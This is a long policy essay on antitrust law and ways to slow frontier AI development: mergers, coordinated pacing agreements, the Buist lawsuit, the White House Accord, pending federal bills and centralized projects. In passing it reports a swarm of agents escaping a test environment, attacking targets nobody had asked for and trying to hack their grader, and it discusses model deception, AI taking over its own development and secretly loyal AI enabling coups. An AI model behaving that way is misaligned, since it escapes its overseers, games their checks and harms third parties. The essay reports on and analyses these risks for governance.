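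Some countries let ministers weigh interests other than competition. In 2008, the British government made financial stability a ground for approving mergers, so that Lloyds TSB could take over the failing bank HBOS despite concerns about competition. It could in principle do the same for AI safety. In Germany, the economics minister can approve a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has prohibited if an overriding public interest justifies it. Either government could use these powers to approve a merger for the sake of safety, but approval would not make the merged company more careful unless the government attached conditions and enforced them.

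American officials have no similar power to approve a harmful merger, though they can choose not to challenge one. Given their current priorities, they are unlikely to let a merger through in order to slow AI down. When Reuters asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department replied that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

Ferguson has also questioned whether AI companies are sincere when they ask for safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Two developers that wanted to merge for safety reasons would probably meet even more suspicion, because a merger alone would not commit them to any limit.

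## Slowing down by agreement instead of by merger

If the authorities let OpenAI and Anthropic merge, the new company could halve its capability research without breaking competition law. If the two stayed separate and agreed to halve their research, their customers could sue them for three times any losses. Research would fall by the same amount in both cases, but the legal difference depends on how many companies make the decision.

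### Why one company can do what two cannot

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A company can't conspire with itself, and in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) the Supreme Court extended this rule to a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary. A jury had found that a steel company and its subsidiary conspired against a new competitor. The Court overturned the verdict because a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have the same interests, so an agreement between them amounts to a decision by one company.

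This single-entity rule would protect a merged developer that chose to slow down. Section 2 of the Act applies to single companies, but it prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, and a company that slows its own research makes it easier for rivals to compete. The main legal obstacle to slowing down through a merger is therefore merger review, which happens before the companies combine.

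Lower courts have disagreed about whether the rule covers partly owned companies, so Microsoft, which owns a minority of OpenAI and trains its own models, would be taking a risk if it agreed with OpenAI on a pace of development. Setting up a joint body doesn't remove the risk either. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that American football's 32 professional teams could break section 1 by acting through the company that licensed their logos, because each team still had its own business interests. Section 1 would probably also apply to the safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning if it set limits on their research.

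Companies that have agreed to merge must stay independent until the deal closes. In 2025, three American oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million penalty after the buyers took control of the target before closing and halted its plans for new wells. Two AI developers that paused training as soon as they signed a merger agreement could be penalized for the same reason.

### How a court might judge a pact

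Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also has competitive benefits, and the plaintiff can then try to show that the companies could have achieved those benefits with less harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so courts don't consider the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this category because it looks like an agreement to limit output.

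Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the transaction, but a developer couldn't rely on that.

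The risk depends on the agreement's design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies its rivals. The rivals then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| Version | Legal risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, as there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
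| Each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger pauses | Moderate | One developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | Lawyers may advise against signing |
| A statute requires the pause | Low | Congress has to pass it |

Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to last, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a rival and assist it has the same defect. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, as Felstead observed in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

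### From an essay to a lawsuit

By June 2026, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them, but did little damage.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive cited this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet, and he worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. "Pacing" meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that they had done so; he didn't propose to stop training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models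 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
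3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that, for the second step, Amodei prefers checkpoints to limits on training compute, which he considers easier to game. For example, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified safety properties before release. A checkpoint probably also carries less legal risk than a limit on compute, because it resembles a product safety standard more than a production quota.

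Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Other company heads replied the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give evaluators similar access, while Elon Musk posted only "Dario is right" (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had spoken against slowing down.

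Altman added on 14 September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day its head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed the talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Yildirim reports that Lehane didn't expect to need a waiver, because airlines are already allowed to share sensitive safety information and companies can exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Those precedents apply to sharing test results and incident reports but not to agreeing on how fast to improve a product, which may be why Amodei was more cautious.

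Four subscribers sued on 18 September. By then, President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, and Attorney General Todd Blanche had declined to take a position on an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business jargon, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's profits.

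In November, Amodei put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Amodei also reported that evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic and the company had taken other first steps on its own.

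### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that makes Grok) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They are asking a federal court in northern California for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

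Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' case rests almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as acceptance and Lehane's disclosure as confirmation. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

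The plaintiffs will probably have the most trouble proving that there was an agreement. Executives can agree that the industry should slow down without promising each other to do anything, and the public statements gave no rate, start date or penalty. It would also be hard to show that subscribers received less, because by mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all replaced the models they were selling when the essay appeared. But the companies talked privately for weeks, and if the case survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, those could reveal firmer commitments.

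Developers that agree to slow down might be able to afford the antitrust damages. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for a service, and slower progress makes it worth 5% less to them for a year. Their loss would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled. A court order against further coordination would do more than damages to stop a slowdown.

The case was still at an early stage in October. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, wrote that no judge had yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. There seems to have been no important ruling since.

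### Ways to make cooperation lawful

Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation even if courts would eventually allow it, as Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

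Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies can notify the government of a joint research project. Courts then judge the project by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff recovers only actual damages instead of triple damages. Joint safety tests could probably qualify already, but a pause couldn't because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover restrictions that are tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, if they have a time limit and a public review process.

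**Guidance from the agencies.** The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines, and several replies called for protection for AI safety work. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. This is the quickest route because it doesn't need Congress. But the agencies can make promises only about their own actions, so state attorneys general and customers like the *Buist* plaintiffs could still sue.

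In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and Felstead suggests a similar rule for dangers from frontier AI. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would give AI developers some protection when they coordinate on safety. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill of this kind in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that it would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Protection for that work wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to slow AI development.

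No exemption seems to have become law by early December. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Banks–Schiff bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, warned in September that any AI legislation would be difficult in the near term.

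An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. EU law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, and Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it, and they can get this badly wrong. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

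### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading developers want to protect their position. Cohere's Aidan Gomez called the plan "a cartel by another name" that would let the largest companies write the rules for everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. He doubts the industry should police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and favour structured safety talks in the meantime.

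Defenders reply that no developer can usefully slow down alone. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a chance to decide what should happen next. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause large training runs for six months, but none did.

A pact to slow down can serve both safety and profit. Suppose three developers each take in 10 a year and spend 8 on the race, leaving a profit of 2. If all three cut their spending to 5 and keep their customers, each makes a profit of 5. If only one cuts its spending and loses 4 in sales, its profit falls to 1. A developer worried about safety therefore needs its rivals to join in, but a developer that cared only about profit would want the same deal, so willingness to sign is weak evidence of a developer's motives.

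A better test is how a pact affects outsiders. A pact that binds only the leaders weakens their position by letting smaller developers catch up. It also loses its safety benefit once an outsider reaches the frontier, so the leaders have both safety and commercial reasons to want rules that cover everyone. Those rules could hurt smaller companies by imposing fixed costs. A testing requirement that cost $20 million a year would take 20% of revenue from a company with $100 million in sales, but only 0.2% from one with $10 billion. Gomez's objection is therefore stronger against broad standards than against a pause by three or four leaders.

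Cooperation on safety can also slow safety work. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, claiming that they had used a joint research programme to delay equipment for cleaning exhaust fumes. The companies settled without admitting the claim. An antitrust exemption for AI developers could allow something similar if it let them agree on how much to spend on safety research, since none would then gain an advantage by spending more.

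The claim that one developer can achieve nothing alone also seems too strong. In Gan's model, one careful lab out of three delivers about a quarter of the benefit of a slowdown by all three. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access without waiting for other developers to do the same, but it has shown no sign of slowing down so far. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed over the year.

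### Agreement and merger compared

| | Agreement | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to announce, slower to verify | Often months of review, then integration |
| Reach | Every developer that signs | Only the companies that combine |
| Reversibility | Easy to end, sometimes too easy | Very hard once staff and models have mixed |
| Enforcement | Outside checks, with a risk of cheating | The owner can order a slowdown but doesn't have to |
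| Competition lost | Mainly on pace, if the terms are narrow | Price, quality, hiring and pace |

An agreement could start sooner than a merger. Within a day, the heads of four developers backed the idea of pacing, whereas Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. But those endorsements contained no limits, and developers that wanted real limits would have to define the triggers, admit inspectors and probably wait for legal protection, which could take as long as a merger review.

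An agreement is easier to reverse than a merger, which matters because nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be. If research showed that they were safe, developers could let an agreement expire and compete as before, but a merged company couldn't easily split its researchers and chips into two rivals. However, an agreement that is easy to leave may collapse when a member gets close to a breakthrough. American courts won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a developer whose rivals cheated would have no remedy except to start racing too.

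A merged company doesn't have this problem internally, because one board controls all its research. But nothing requires the board to slow down, and competition from the remaining rivals gives it a reason not to. If the company promised to use the merger to be more cautious, outsiders would still need to check that it did.

A merger also reduces competition more than a narrow pact would. Developers under a pact could still compete on prices, customer service and pay. The pact's advantage would shrink if developers learned enough about each other's plans from regular meetings about release dates to coordinate on prices as well, so an exemption would need to limit what they may discuss.

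Gan's figures allow a rough comparison between an agreement and the loss of a lab. With three labs racing, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 53% if one lab shuts down, and to 47% if all three follow a common rule that delays the most advanced AI by at most a year. If the rule had a probability *p* of holding and the labs otherwise raced as before, the average probability of catastrophe would be (75 − 28*p*)%. The rule would then reduce the risk more than closing a lab if *p* were above about 79%. If the three labs decided independently, each would have to be about 92% likely to comply. That is a demanding standard, but the threshold would probably be lower if the alternative were a real merger, because the buyer would keep the third lab's chips running.

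Agreements can also include foreign developers more easily than mergers can. The American and Chinese governments would be very unlikely to let a leading American developer merge with a Chinese one, but they could agree on limits without involving antitrust law. According to Parekh, Amodei considers a joint ban on AI for biological weapons feasible, a treaty limiting how fast AI improves itself barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. He also thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, so without such a treaty, even a lawful American pact would have to be short.

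## Supervising few developers or many

Somebody outside the companies has to check that a slowdown is happening, whether it comes from a merger, an agreement or a law. Having fewer developers would simplify that job, but it would also leave the supervisor with fewer companies to compare and make each company harder to punish.

### Fewer sites and fewer parties

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. A regulator that employed 60 of them could station 10 at each of six developers or 20 at each of three. The gain from having fewer developers is smaller if merged companies keep all their data centres and research programmes running, because the inspectors then have as much to inspect as before.

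A rule is also easier to keep among fewer developers. If every pair of developers has to trust each other to comply, going from six developers to three cuts the number of pairs from 15 to three. A smaller field also has fewer careless rivals who could trigger the exceptions in some developers' safety policies.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how regulation can be easier when an industry has few producers. A fairly small number of companies made these chemicals, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so governments could regulate factories instead of millions of refrigerators. The analogy to AI is loose, because DuPont expected to sell substitutes, whereas a frontier developer has nothing to sell in place of a better model.

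Regulators can get much of this benefit without any mergers by supervising only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, proposed duties that increase with a developer's size. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, praised it for focusing on "the handful of companies" at the front of the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

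### Comparisons and second opinions

A regulator that supervises only one company can't easily tell whether the company is doing well. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer showed how a regulator can judge what a company's costs should be from the costs of similar companies. This is why British law has special merger rules for water companies. Households can't switch between them, but the competition authority must still consider whether a merger would make it harder for the water regulator to compare companies.

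An AI regulator would also need to compare developers. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute goes to safety would be more useful alongside figures from OpenAI and Google, and each merger would leave the regulator with one fewer developer to compare.

Rivals can also find each other's faults directly. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. This evidence comes from the AI industry, but one exercise isn't enough to tell how often rivals catch dangers that a developer has missed.

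A monopolist could set up a second team to act as a rival. The United States did this with nuclear weapons when it founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and scientists at each still review the other's work. But keeping two full laboratories would eliminate most of the saving in inspection.

### When the state needs the company

A government that depends on one supplier may be unable to punish it. NASA avoided such dependence for a while by paying both Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft for its astronauts. Boeing's craft developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, so the two astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule and NASA was left relying on SpaceX. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would start decommissioning the capsule, though he took this back within hours. A government whose defences ran on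 one developer's models would be in a similar position if it wanted to switch off a dangerous model.

When many customers rely on one supplier, its mistakes also spread further. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but still grounded flights around the world. If most companies used models from one developer, a flaw in those models could do more damage, and nobody could use another developer's model as an independent monitor.

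Having several suppliers doesn't always protect the public, though, because a government that wants to misuse AI can look for a willing one. Suppose each developer has an independent 50% chance of refusing an improper order. A single developer would block it half the time, but four would all refuse only 6% of the time. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The government could thus turn to another developer quickly, but it may not have obtained what Anthropic had refused, because OpenAI said that its agreement kept similar limits.

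### Influence over the rules

Large companies have more reason to lobby, because each collects more of the benefit. Suppose a favourable law is worth $100 million to AI developers and a campaign for it costs $20 million. With ten equal developers, each would gain only $10 million, so none would pay for the campaign on its own. With two, each would gain $50 million and might well pay. A trade association can narrow this difference by splitting the cost among its members.

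There is good evidence for this effect in other industries. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti studied American mergers between 1999 and 2017 and found large, lasting increases in lobbying afterward. More lobbying doesn't always mean more success, but this evidence is stronger than the evidence for most arguments about supervision, which rest on single cases.

AI developers already have considerable influence without merging. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal AI law among members of Congress. Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to prevent a dangerous release.

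### Researchers who leave over safety

Employees often know about a danger before any inspector does, and they can complain more freely if they have somewhere else to work. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the OpenAI team that was promised 20% of the company's compute, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and he joined Anthropic the same month. If the two companies had merged, he would have had to join a developer further from the frontier or leave this kind of work.

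But the freedom to leave can weaken a company's own supervision. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the dismissal last once the staff had another employer waiting.

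Both cases come from frontier AI, so they don't rely on analogy. But there are only two, and researchers who stayed silent because they had no good alternative would not appear in the record.

### The White House Accord

The main American attempt to supervise frontier developers shows what is possible when there are few of them. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

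The two-page document describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including biological, chemical and hacking risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
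4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

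The board committee has a softer deadline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" for the committee to meet by 31 January.

The companies had a common set of dates nine weeks after the signing, and they could settle them with officials in one meeting. That would probably have been harder with sixty companies. But a small group can also leave out companies that matter. Microsoft and Amazon both train large models of their own, but they attended the September event without signing, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

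According to that article's title, Zuckerberg wrote the document that Meta then signed. This fits the worry about political influence, though a company that had to follow the rules might also know best which ones were practical.

The Accord is almost entirely voluntary. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what it asks. The text says Congress might later turn the Accord's steps into law.

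The task force has some informal power. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair. In October, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The FTC also reviews mergers, so a developer that wants a deal approved may have a further reason to cooperate on safety. This could also tempt officials to review a merger less strictly in return for promises.

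#### Pressure without published rules

The government has already gone beyond voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these controls and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

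Members of both parties asked the department for its legal authority, its technical evidence and its criteria, according to Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The framework for reviewing frontier models was itself confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group.)

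Because there are so few developers, officials can call each one privately. Supervising a hundred would force them to publish rules. Private pressure is fast, but a company can't plan for it and the public can't tell whether officials treat all developers alike.

### Bills that would create a regulator

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that government, not companies, should set binding standards, and that independent audits should be mandatory. Eleven AI bills had left committee by then, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026).

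By December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Who checks the models | Can the government block a model? | Limits on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire | No | None |
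| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Yes | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, since release needs approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside each company | Yes | The regulator could set them |

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version already went well beyond the Accord. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that developers would have had to report serious incidents within 72 hours and appear in a public register. Reportable incidents included theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceived its developer, even if nobody had been harmed yet.

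The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It could also require them to keep people in charge of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI development. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Leading models have recently held first place for a median of about seven weeks, so at that rate the lead would change about eleven times before those measures applied.

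The number of developers would affect these designs differently. Government evaluators inside each company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could cover fewer developers with less staff. The other two bills rely on private verifiers, who need to be able to afford to lose a client if they are to stay independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, even though the $52 million it earned from Enron in 2000 was less than 1% of its revenue. An organisation that audited only frontier models would get about a sixth of its income from each client if it had six equal clients, and half if it had two. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this risk by requiring a yearly government report on whether auditors remained independent.

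Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would probably have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

### One project instead of several

The most complete form of consolidation would merge all the frontier developers in one or more countries into a single project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some version of this by 2027 or 2028. He thought that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a secure lead would leave time for safety work.

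In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concluded that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. They found the effects on racing and security hard to predict, but expected a single project to concentrate power considerably. They preferred measures that would help whether there was one project or several. Nobody has run a centralised project of this kind for AI, so both sides rely on reasoning and analogy.

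A single project would end racing among Western companies and could slow down if its lead over China grew. It would also pool the companies' chips, and China might respond by racing harder. The Manhattan Project suggests that a project may not slow down once it is ahead. American scientists began it because they feared a German atomic bomb, and they continued after intelligence in late 1944 showed that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who then left for reasons of conscience. He had no rival project to join and later moved into medical physics.

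**Security.** Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing their best model to spies in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 27%, so merging them into a single project would make a theft less likely unless the project's own risk were above 27%. But a thief would then get the combined work of all three, and foreign governments would try harder to steal it. Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's designs to the Soviet Union despite its military guards and strict secrecy. Governments could also require strong security at several companies without merging them.

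**Abuse of power.** In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders who seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. They worry most about AI systems loyal to one person, secretly or openly, and about a small group having capabilities that nobody else can match. A single project would make such a concentration of capabilities much more likely. Supporters of a single project reply that a democratic government is more accountable than a company's founder. That depends on courts and legislators being able to inspect the project, even though secrecy is supposed to protect it.

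A government that runs the only project would also supervise itself. The United States tried this with civilian nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated. Critics complained for years that the agency put promotion ahead of regulation, and Congress split it in 1974.

International projects could spread control more widely. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose that only a single secure institution, run by several countries, be allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would stay below a limit on training compute. This would address racing directly, but only if governments could detect and stop projects that broke the limit. Such enforcement would be useful even if the institution were never built.

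Joint projects also tend to be slow. The seven partners building the ITER fusion reactor in France signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later. They now plan to begin research operations in 2034. Such delays might be welcome in an AI project meant to gain time, provided no member lost patience and started a faster project at home.
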